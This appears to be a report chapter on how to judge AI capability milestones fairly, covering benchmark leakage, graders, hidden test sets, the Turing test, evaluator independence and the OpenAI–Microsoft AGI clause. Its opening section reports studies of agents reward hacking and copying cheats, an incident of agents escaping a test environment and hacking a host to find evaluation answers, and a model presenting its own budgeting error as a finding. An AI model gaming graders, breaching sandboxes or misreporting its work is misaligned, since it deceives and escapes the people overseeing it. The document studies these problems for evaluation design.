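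### Exploiting the grader

Reward hacking, or exploiting the grader, means getting credit for work that doesn't do the task. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, and a model can learn to pass the check without solving the problem.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94 per cent also cheated.

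Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Agents also carried cheating over to new problems. Among those given a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

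These rates could be much lower elsewhere, because the instructions in this setting made the visible tests the standard for acceptance. But many benchmarks also accept whatever passes an automatic check. If a milestone lets a team of agents share its work, judges should start each task with new agents and an empty record, because clearing the record didn't undo the effect of what the agents had already seen.

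Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models and averaged the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent.

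With differences this large, the same flawed grader could overstate one model's ability far more than another's. But we can't infer a model's advantage on another test directly from these rates, because tests differ in how easy they are to cheat on and Gray Swan's definition is broad. It includes agents that cross a boundary they shouldn't as well as agents that tamper with a scorer (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

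Organisers also have to keep the answers from the system itself. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. An agreement with OpenAI to leave the answers alone wouldn't have prevented this. Organisers should store the answers where the system can't reach them, and the judges should have a log of everything it tried to open.

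The judges should also inspect some of the work that passed, because work that fools an automatic grader is recorded as a pass. If they find cheating, they should mark that task as failed and then check every other pass, because a system that cheated on one task in a small sample has probably cheated on others that nobody inspected.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

A model that a company has tuned to benchmarks may do worse at real work than its scores suggest. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on some of its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the work by hand to the standard it expects of its employees.

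In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

The gap is good evidence that the index leaves out something that matters for Epoch's work, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI optimised Astra for benchmarks. A model can have real abilities that benchmarks happen to measure and still lack others that Epoch's tasks require.

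Models with the same index score can also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A lead in mathematics may not help much with designing a chart. But different strengths can't easily explain all of November's gap, because in October the same two models both scored 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks, according to Hong and colleagues.

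The October round also had only 11 tasks. With so few, one model could lead by 17 points on average by scoring 62 points higher on three tasks and the same on the other eight.

A better test for narrow optimisation is to write new items for the benchmarks in the index. If Astra's scores fell on the new items and Fable's didn't, that would be strong evidence that Astra's original scores were inflated. If both models' scores held up, the gap between them at work would have to come from something else. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that its mathematical ability, at least, isn't confined to benchmarks.

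A score of 65 per cent means that the output met 65 per cent of the items on Epoch's marking scheme, some of which are easier than others. It doesn't mean that a model could take over 65 per cent of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an output budget, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. A milestone about replacing workers should therefore count acceptable pieces of work, because an average of partial marks can rise substantially while none of the work is acceptable.

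Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test challenging, but it lowers the scores of later models that would have passed that task. A milestone that relies on a changing test should keep the old tasks, or at least use the version that was current when the parties agreed the terms.

### Hidden tasks, and how they leak

ARC Prize scores leading models on hidden tasks so that they can't do well by memorising the public ones. The ARC Prize testing policy distinguishes two hidden sets because some tests expose tasks more than others.

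ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. These run on their suppliers' computers, so it has to send the tasks to companies that might benefit from knowing them. It requires a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company keeps no copy, and it keeps web search off because a search could put the text of a task online. It still admits "the possibility of limited leakage over time", which is why it calls the set semi-private. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which it uses for its competition. An organiser can run an open model on its own computers, so the tasks never leave them, but it can't test a model this way if the company won't hand it over.

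ARC Prize's policy also restricts verified testing of commercial services to those with more than $10 million in monthly revenue. The reasoning is that companies with many customers have to build models that work generally. This has some merit, but large companies also have the most to gain from a high score, so a revenue requirement is a poor substitute for keeping the test secret.

Comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal some narrow optimisation. If the two sets are equally hard, a system that gets 85 per cent on the public tasks and 60 per cent on the hidden ones has probably benefited from seeing the public tasks, or others very like them. ARC Prize allows the outside submissions it verifies a difference of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public and hidden sets aren't equally hard in every version.

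These limits work less well when the hidden set is easier, as in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize expects scores to be higher on the hidden games than on the public ones, but it allows a difference of up to 15 points in either direction. A submission that scored 60 per cent on the public games and 46 per cent on the hidden ones would be within the limit, even though its hidden score was expected to be higher. A limit that allowed hidden scores to be 15 points higher but only a few points lower would catch more overfitting.

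ARC Prize also tracks changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores, and says that a narrowing gap can be a sign that the semi-private set has leaked. That makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores are normally higher and a leak would raise the semi-private scores towards them. On ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap, because the semi-private scores are already higher. When a system scores nearly 100 per cent on both sets, the gap can't show whether there has been a leak.

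If ARC Prize finds that somebody has targeted its hidden tasks, it can remove the result, announce the removal and bar them from future tests. These penalties deter companies only if ARC Prize can detect that tasks have leaked. For a single high-stakes milestone, it would be safer to use a hidden set once and then publish it, so that a leak during the test can't affect a later one.

### Writing the tasks after the freeze

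The organiser first publishes a general description of what the test covers, and the supplier hands over its frozen system. Writers with no connection to the supplier then produce the tasks, so the tasks can't leak before the system is frozen. People from the comparison group try the tasks to confirm that they are clear and solvable. The system then takes the test once, before anyone publishes the tasks.

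Choosing the subjects secretly makes imitation harder. Suppose the description lists 100 kinds of work and the organiser draws five at random after the freeze. A supplier that had prepared specially for half the list would have about a 3 per cent chance of having prepared for all five. If it had prepared for 80, the chance would be 32 per cent. Preparing well for all 100 would defeat the draw, but a system that could do 100 very different kinds of work would be much closer to AGI than one that had learned a single test. The list has to be varied, because a supplier could cover 100 kinds of spreadsheet with one kind of preparation.

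New tasks may be harder or easier than the organiser intended, which matters if the pass mark comes from an older test. The time a person needs for a task isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that AI success rates on freelance projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes, but failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music.

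A more reliable method is to run both tests on an older reference system whose training ended before anybody wrote either set of tasks. If it scores 60 per cent on the old test and 45 on the new one, the new test is probably harder. The organiser can then replace some tasks before the real attempt, but not after seeing the candidate's answers.

### Commissioned work

Narrow optimisation is less of a problem when a test uses work that somebody paid for. A company can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice architecture exam without making it a better architect, because the exam and the job require different skills. If the test is instead to produce a floor plan that a client would accept, a system that learns to pass has learned to do something useful.

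The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

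The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The top score therefore rose from 6 projects to 38 and then to about 99, which is far too large an increase to be luck. Some of the gain up to July came from a better harness, which included a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved it or the budget ran out.

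The index also shows why the choice of grader matters. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on four older models, whose work people had accepted 3.3 per cent of the time. On two newer models, people accepted 6.25 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 8.33 per cent of Opus 4.8's, but the judge accepted 17.9 and 18.8 per cent. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but with a pass mark of 15 per cent it would have wrongly passed both newer models.

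In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered a good-looking one made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to be rendered from a 3D model, but that model was untextured and malformed. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right program. The Center for AI Safety says that AI judges are still weak at using such software, so for now a milestone based on commissioned work needs human graders with professional tools and enough time.

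Tests based on real work are also subject to Goodhart's law. AI companies now quote the Remote Labor Index when they launch models, which gives them a reason to train on similar projects. That training might make models better at freelance work in general, or it might mostly teach them what the evaluators like, in which case rising scores would overstate their progress. To tell the two apart, a milestone could require new projects commissioned after the freeze, ideally by clients who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. This would be expensive, and would still leave out work that freelancers don't do.

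### Live questioning by hostile examiners

A person who makes up questions during the test can follow up a suspicious answer or change the subject without warning, and no developer can put those questions in the training data. This is the main appeal of the Turing test, but the test has rewarded tricks for most of its history.

Even simple programs could fool some people. In the 1960s ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by giving stock replies to key words, convinced some users that it understood them. Ng notes in The Batch that programs in the Loebner contest had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that this perhaps mattered more than intelligence.

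Eugene Goostman, the chatbot in the 2014 contest, had the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. It convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Neither side of the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, a $20,000 bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, accepted the result. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Ray Kurzweil, who had bet on the machines, published a transcript to show how weak the program was and expected a long run of dubious claims.

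In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people exchange messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the human. When the models were instructed to play a particular kind of person, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of tests and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56 per cent. They picked ELIZA in 23 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent.

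This was a properly controlled experiment, and GPT-4.5 clearly passed it. But half of its success depended on the persona, which added nothing to its ability to reason or work. The judges chose the machine over the actual human 73 per cent of the time, so they were evidently relying on poor clues. They were students and online volunteers, and they had five minutes, which isn't long enough to find most of a model's weaknesses.

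Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a harder test. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and the human confederates (the people the AI competes with) must all be experts on current AI and how it fails, and must all try to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the confederates. In October 2025, the combined estimate of 175 forecasters for the first pass was May 2029.

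The difficulty of the test depends more on the number of confederates than it seems to. Suppose ten judges can't tell the AI from a person and guess at random. With one confederate, the AI passes if five judges rate it above that person, which happens about 62 per cent of the time. With five confederates, it passes if five judges each rate it above at least one of them, which happens more than 99 per cent of the time. Even if each judge had a 40 per cent chance of correctly ranking it the least human of the six, more than twice the rate from guessing, it would pass about 83 per cent of the time. The question allows any format, so an organiser could make the test much easier by adding confederates.

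The Turing test rewards imitation, a more basic problem that better judges and longer conversations can't fix. Communications of the ACM's *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* describes an October 2025 meeting in London where researchers argued for retiring the test. Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton thought Turing had overestimated people, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people".

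A capable AI can also fail a Turing test. If it answers a hard question instantly, or in 40 languages, it gives itself away as a machine. Turing recognised this in 1950 and suggested that the machine would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic. A model that always admits to being an AI would also fail, however capable it was.

Ng's proposal, the Turing-AGI Test, keeps the Turing test's live judge but does not require the AI to pass as human. The AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and ordinary office software, and the judge designs several days of work that neither has seen in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

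One judge's choice of job would still be a small sample, and a hostile judge could keep setting jobs until the AI failed one. People have odd gaps in their abilities too, so an examiner with unlimited time could probably fail anyone. The rules should fix the number of jobs and the time for each before the test starts, and give the same jobs to several professionals. If most of the professionals also fail a job, it shouldn't count against the AI.

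## Who may judge: independence and conflicts of interest

Fixed rules limit an examiner's discretion but don't remove it. In Ng's test, somebody still has to decide whether the AI handled its calls as well as a skilled operator would have. A judge who wants a particular result can often reach it by how they decide the borderline cases, without breaking any rule.

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could sway a judge. Having one doesn't show that the judge has done anything wrong. Aguilera Briones advises recording the interest without guessing at motives, which is sensible because outsiders can check a shareholding but not a motive.

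### Ties that can sway a judge

Shares are the easiest tie to measure. If a judge owns $500,000 of a developer's stock and a yes would raise the price by 10 per cent, the judge gains $50,000 by saying yes. Disclosing the shares doesn't change that gain, so the judge has to sell them or step down. Shares in a rival create the opposite incentive and need the same remedy. Disclosure is enough when the judge has only a small stake through a pension fund that owns a little of every large company. If $2,000 of the judge's pension is invested in the developer, the same rise is worth $200.

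Judges who have bet on the outcome have a financial interest in it, as shareholders do, and their pride is involved too. Marcus and Brundage have promised their stakes to charity, but both would still be poor judges of their bet because they have publicly taken sides.

A judge's past job at the developer matters more for the ties that remain, such as unsold shares or close friends on the team, than for the old salary. The hope of a future job there is harder to detect, since a judge can want one without having applied. One remedy is for judges to promise not to work for the developer for two years after the verdict.

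How much a developer's funding threatens a judge's independence depends on the size of the funding and its conditions. An organisation that gets 5 per cent of its budget from a developer can afford to lose the money, but one that gets half may have to lay off staff if it displeases the developer.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh result may lose early access to the developer's next model. Disclosing this dependence does little, because it is already widely known and disclosure doesn't remove it. A better remedy is a contract, signed before the test, that guarantees access until the verdict is final and lets the evaluator publish whatever it finds.

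Reputational ties are the most awkward, because almost anyone who knows enough to judge AGI has written about it. Aguilera Briones lists reputational and intellectual interests separately from financial ones and warns against treating a disagreement over doctrine as a conflict of interest. A researcher who doubts that language models can be generally intelligent could still judge fairly whether one had organised a party. But someone who had spent two years predicting that no model would do so by the deadline would also be judging their own forecast.

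The table suggests a remedy for each tie. The lines between the columns are a judgement and could reasonably fall elsewhere.

| Tie | Disclosure is enough if | The judge should recuse if | The tie should disqualify if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | The shares are a tiny part of a broad fund | A close relative holds shares in the developer | The judge holds shares or options in the developer or a direct rival |
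| Funding | The gift is small and arrives before the test | The developer supplies much of the judge's budget | The fee depends on the verdict |
| Employment | The judge left years ago and kept no shares | The judge left recently | The judge works there or is discussing a job |
| Access | A contract guarantees it whatever the result | The developer can withdraw it at will | The developer can also veto publication |
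| A bet | Only points on a forecasting site are at stake | A close colleague has money on the outcome | The judge has money on the outcome |
| Reputation | The judge has general views about AI | The judge has campaigned for or against this developer | The judge has publicly forecast this verdict |

Recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest, works well in an organisation that tests many developers, because a colleague can take over the case. A panel formed to give a single verdict has no other cases, so a judge who recuses has in effect left the panel. Its organisers should therefore appoint substitutes at the start. If they wait until a judge withdraws, both sides may already know which replacement would help them.

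### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI was the original judge of the AGI milestone with the most money at stake so far, even though it had a financial interest in the outcome. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and by 2023 its investments had passed $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would declare AGI too early.

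OpenAI described AGI in two ways in 2019. Its public announcement of the deal with Microsoft described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract used the Charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that outsiders could not read the 36-page contract until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. A system with expert knowledge of many fields that needed constant prompting might fit the announcement's description without meeting the contract's standard.

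A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial threshold. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes these terms from a December 2024 report by The Information.

This gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's rights by pointing to a clever model with no commercial value. But the test required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have met it before earning them. When the report came out, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect a profitable year until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Anyone who declared AGI before the profits arrived would have been relying on a forecast,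 presumably based on OpenAI's own figures.

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a newspaper report, OpenAI's executives believed they could soon declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Each company's opinion matched its financial interest, so neither was in a position to persuade the other, even if both were sincere.

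In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The agreement also determined what each company would gain or lose from the panel's decision.

| Matter | If the panel verified AGI | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | They would end | They would continue |
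| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including on its Azure cloud | They would end | They would continue |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | It would end | It would last until 2030 |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | They would last until 2032, even for AGI | They would last until 2032 |

OpenAI therefore gained from a yes and Microsoft mostly gained from a no. The revenue share was 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion in a year, the verdict would determine which company kept $10 billion of it. But Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so if OpenAI kept the $10 billion, about $2.7 billion of it would indirectly belong to Microsoft. Ignoring tax, a yes would still cost Microsoft about $7.3 billion that year.

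Microsoft also had reasons to want a yes. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion and might have risen on the news. A declaration would also have lifted the agreement's limit on the computing Microsoft could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology. These gains probably wouldn't have outweighed the loss of the payments and the exclusive rights, but describing a company only as "the side that wants a no" can leave out part of its interest.

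The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it could reject a false claim of AGI but could not act if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. That mattered because OpenAI might also have had reasons to stay silent. Aguilera Briones notes that declaring AGI can help a company raise money, while delaying the declaration can help it avoid regulatory and contractual problems.

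Microsoft and OpenAI called the panel independent but never published the information outsiders needed to assess it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Their announcement also left out who would pay the members, what evidence OpenAI would have to show them and how they would vote. Without names, outsiders couldn't check whether members held shares in the companies or had worked for them.

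In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The statement may have reassured investors that the new deals hadn't altered OpenAI's existing deal with Microsoft, but outsiders could learn little from it because the companies had published neither the current definition nor the details of the process.

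Two months later, the companies removed most of the reason for having a judge. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but became non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

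Willison's conclusion that the AGI clause was dead is true of the payments, but the April announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's access to research methods, which the panel could have ended before 2030. Aguilera Briones observes that the public documents don't show whether the panel still has a role or why the companies changed the terms. Brockman said in September that the term AGI no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement, which suggests that none of the agreement's terms now depend on it.

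The companies solved their problem by replacing a judgement with a date, which is often the best solution for a payment. A date doesn't show what a system can do, so bettors, forecasters and regulators still need a judge. ARC Prize has published much more about how it tries to judge fairly.

### ARC Prize's rules

ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation whose donors include AI laboratories. It discloses every donor, including those that give computing credits instead of cash. Donors get no access to hidden tasks or future designs and no say in what the foundation tests, how it tests or when it publishes.

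Board members and staff must disclose any personal interest in a laboratory whose models the foundation tests, including shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs. They must then recuse themselves from decisions about testing that laboratory's models or publishing the results. This is stricter than the rule suggested above for people who left a company many years ago.

The recusal rule is weaker in dealing with rivals. As written, it requires a board member who owns shares in OpenAI to withdraw from decisions about OpenAI, but lets them take part in decisions about Anthropic, whose low score might help OpenAI. For a public ranking, recusal should therefore cover direct competitors as well.

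The rules also deal with personal interests more thoroughly than with the foundation's own. Recusal can address an employee's shares in a donor, but not the foundation's dependence on donors for its budget. Publishing the list of donors helps, especially if it shows what share of the budget each one provides. No single laboratory should provide so much that the foundation couldn't survive losing its funding in a dispute.

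The publication deadline is good protection against pressure. ARC Prize must publish a public model's result within 30 days of finishing the test, and an unreleased model's result within 30 days of its release. No sponsor can impose a longer delay, so a company can't pay to hide a poor score for a product on sale. But if a developer has a model tested, sees a bad result and never releases that version, the rule doesn't require publication. A milestone that counts attempts should set the deadline from the end of the test, whether or not the model is released.

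ARC Prize's independent panel consists of three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. They review the testing policy, the scoring method and the security of the tasks, but not every result. The foundation's board chooses which outside claims to investigate and asks the panel for a second opinion when it wants one. This is reasonable for an organisation that publishes scores all year, since unpaid or part-time reviewers could hardly check them all. But when a milestone will be settled only once, with a lot of money at stake, independent reviewers should examine the result itself.

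ARC Prize's board also handles suspected violations. After an investigation, it takes advice from the academic panel and recommends a penalty. The policy covers submissions that break the rules in detail but doesn't specifically address complaints against ARC Prize itself. If a developer accused the staff of favouring a donor, the board would be investigating its own organisation. The academics would be the obvious people to lead that inquiry, but the policy gives them only an advisory role.

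### FrontierMath and a funder with access

Epoch AI disclosed too late who had funded FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. It introduced the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't reveal OpenAI's funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a record score of about 25 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

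In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged the mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

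Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The released o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version and had probably given it more computing power. Still, outsiders couldn't rule out an unfair advantage, and the people best placed to warn them had agreed not to speak.

Funding, access and secrecy each made the others worse. If Epoch had disclosed the funding on the first day, contributors could have taken it into account when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have treated the score with more caution, but OpenAI would still have had the answers. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI at least partly addresses that access.

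A held-back set of 50 problems can detect only a large advantage from seeing the answers. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on 250 problems whose answers its developer has seen. If that access gave the model no advantage, it would usually score within about eight points of 40 per cent on 50 equally hard problems the developer has not seen. A score of 20 per cent would be hard to explain by chance, but a score of 30 per cent or less would happen by chance about one time in ten. An organiser that takes a developer's money should therefore hold back a larger set, or preferably all the problems.

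ARC Prize's rule that donors get no privileged access to hidden tasks would have prevented the worst of this. Its rule on disclosing donors would have dealt with the rest, if no confidentiality agreement could override it. A milestone's author should require evaluators to disclose any such agreement, and should reject any evaluator whose funder can require silence.

### Evidence that only the evaluator can see

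An evaluator with no shares and no secret funder may still be unable to show the public why it reached its verdict. Suppose a developer says its model has organised 50 parties without human help, but publishes only 40 of the logs. The other ten contain customers' private details, so only the evaluator sees them.

In six of those ten, an employee stepped in to deal with the caterer. The model needed help with 12 per cent of the parties, but someone who read only the public logs would think it never needed any.

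This is a strong argument for letting an outside evaluator see confidential material. The evaluator can say that the hidden logs lowered its opinion and roughly what they were about. But readers can't check its interpretation, such as whether the employee was correcting the model's mistake or only answering a call that the model could have taken. The evaluator also can't rule out that the model organised other parties badly and the developer never mentioned them.

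If a developer's logs contain trade secrets, judges may not be able to publish all their evidence. They should say what kind of evidence they are withholding and what their verdict would be without it. The secret logs don't matter much if the public evidence is enough for a yes. But if the logs change the verdict from no to yes, everyone else has to trust the judges, so a second evaluator with no connection to the judges should examine the same files before the verdict becomes final.

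A developer can also withhold evidence by ending a test. If a developer refuses to supply logs that the judges need, the rules should treat the milestone as not demonstrated, so that the developer can't turn a weak result into an uncertain one. For a milestone that triggers a safety duty, missing evidence should count in favour of a yes instead.

### Standards for evaluators

Older industries have rules for laboratories that test other people's products. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to keep commercial and financial pressure from compromising its impartiality. The laboratory must continually check for risks to its impartiality from its ownership, management, staff, finances and contracts, and be able to show how it removes or reduces any it finds.

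ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't treat every relationship as a risk, and it lets a manufacturer pay for a test. This is reasonable, because few organisations could afford to run an expensive evaluation without developers' fees. The important conditions are that the fee doesn't depend on the result and that losing one customer wouldn't ruin the laboratory. But the standard assumes that the laboratory has a sound method. It can help ensure that somebody runs a benchmark honestly, but it can't make a vague criterion such as "Oscar-calibre" precise.

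AI evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. These three conditions belong together because an evaluator with no ties to a developer can still learn little if it gets only an hour with the model, and it cannot share what it learns if the developer forbids it to publish.

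The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A milestone's author could specify one of these levels. AVERI itself would be a poor choice to judge Miles Brundage's bet with Marcus, however good its methods, because Brundage founded it.

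Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to using qualified independent evaluators for models that may pose systemic risks. The code allows exceptions, including when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company still chooses its evaluator, and an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a list of approved evaluators and assigning one at random.

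### A governance audit

Aguilera Briones's audit provides questions for comparing these arrangements: who wrote the criterion, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, what outside check or appeal exists, and who can change the rules. The table applies these questions to the AGI clause before and after October 2025, and to ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Question | AGI clause, before October 2025 | AGI clause, October 2025 to April 2026 | ARC Prize's leaderboard |
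|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criterion? | OpenAI and Microsoft, using OpenAI's Charter at first | OpenAI and Microsoft, in terms they kept private | ARC Prize |
| Who has an interest in the verdict? | Both companies | Both companies | The laboratories, some of them donors, and ARC Prize, which wants people to use its benchmark |
| Who certifies the result? | OpenAI | OpenAI declares and the panel verifies | ARC Prize |
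| What outside check or appeal exists? | None known | The panel, with no published appeal | Academics review the policy, and anyone can watch replays of the games |
| Who can change the rules? | The two companies | The two companies | ARC Prize, with advice from the academics |

The audit has no total score because a good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the October 2025 panel improved certification, but the public still couldn't read the criterion. Company safety frameworks have a different mix of good and bad answers. Aguilera Briones finds that OpenAI and Anthropic both certify their own compliance with capability thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic publishes a record of changes and says it wants outside review, while OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions with advice from an internal safety group.

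The audit describes a judge but sets no standard for which answers are good enough, and someone choosing a judge needs one. At a minimum, nobody with a large interest in the verdict should certify it alone, and rule changes should apply only to later attempts. ARC Prize meets both conditions fairly well. The AGI clause failed the first until October 2025. Whether it met the second was never clear, because the two companies could rewrite their contract whenever both agreed.

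That freedom was acceptable between the companies because each could refuse a change, but no one else could. If a government had tied a law to the same definition of AGI, two private companies could have altered the law's effect by amending their contract. Aguilera Briones is mainly concerned with countries that adopt thresholds written elsewhere. He says a country can safely use a foreign standard if it can examine the standard, dispute its use and refuse revisions.

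He also applies the audit to himself and acknowledges that he would benefit professionally if people adopted his framework. He compares this to a scientist's interest in a measuring instrument rather than in one of its readings. The distinction is useful but imperfect. ARC Prize has no obvious reason to want a particular model to pass, but people may lose interest in its benchmark if every model scores 100 per cent or none scores above zero.

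### Do strict rules exclude the best judges?

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares. Excluding all of them could leave an honest panel that doesn't notice when a test harness contains the answers. Aguilera Briones goes further and suggests that everyone capable of defining AGI may have a stake in the result.

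The shortage of qualified judges without ties to AI companies is a serious objection, but it applies to some tasks much more than to others. Judging a legal brief takes a good lawyer and judging a floor plan takes an architect, and many thousands of both have no connection to an AI company. Only the technical checks, such as looking for leaked tasks or a tailored harness, require people who know how the models work. Experts with ties can help with those checks by answering the panel's questions in writing, so that others can challenge their answers, while only people with no stake vote.

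Rival companies have the necessary skill and a strong motive to find faults. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies came close to a deal, but the plan collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Two rivals can also go easy on each other, since each knows that the other will soon be judging its work.

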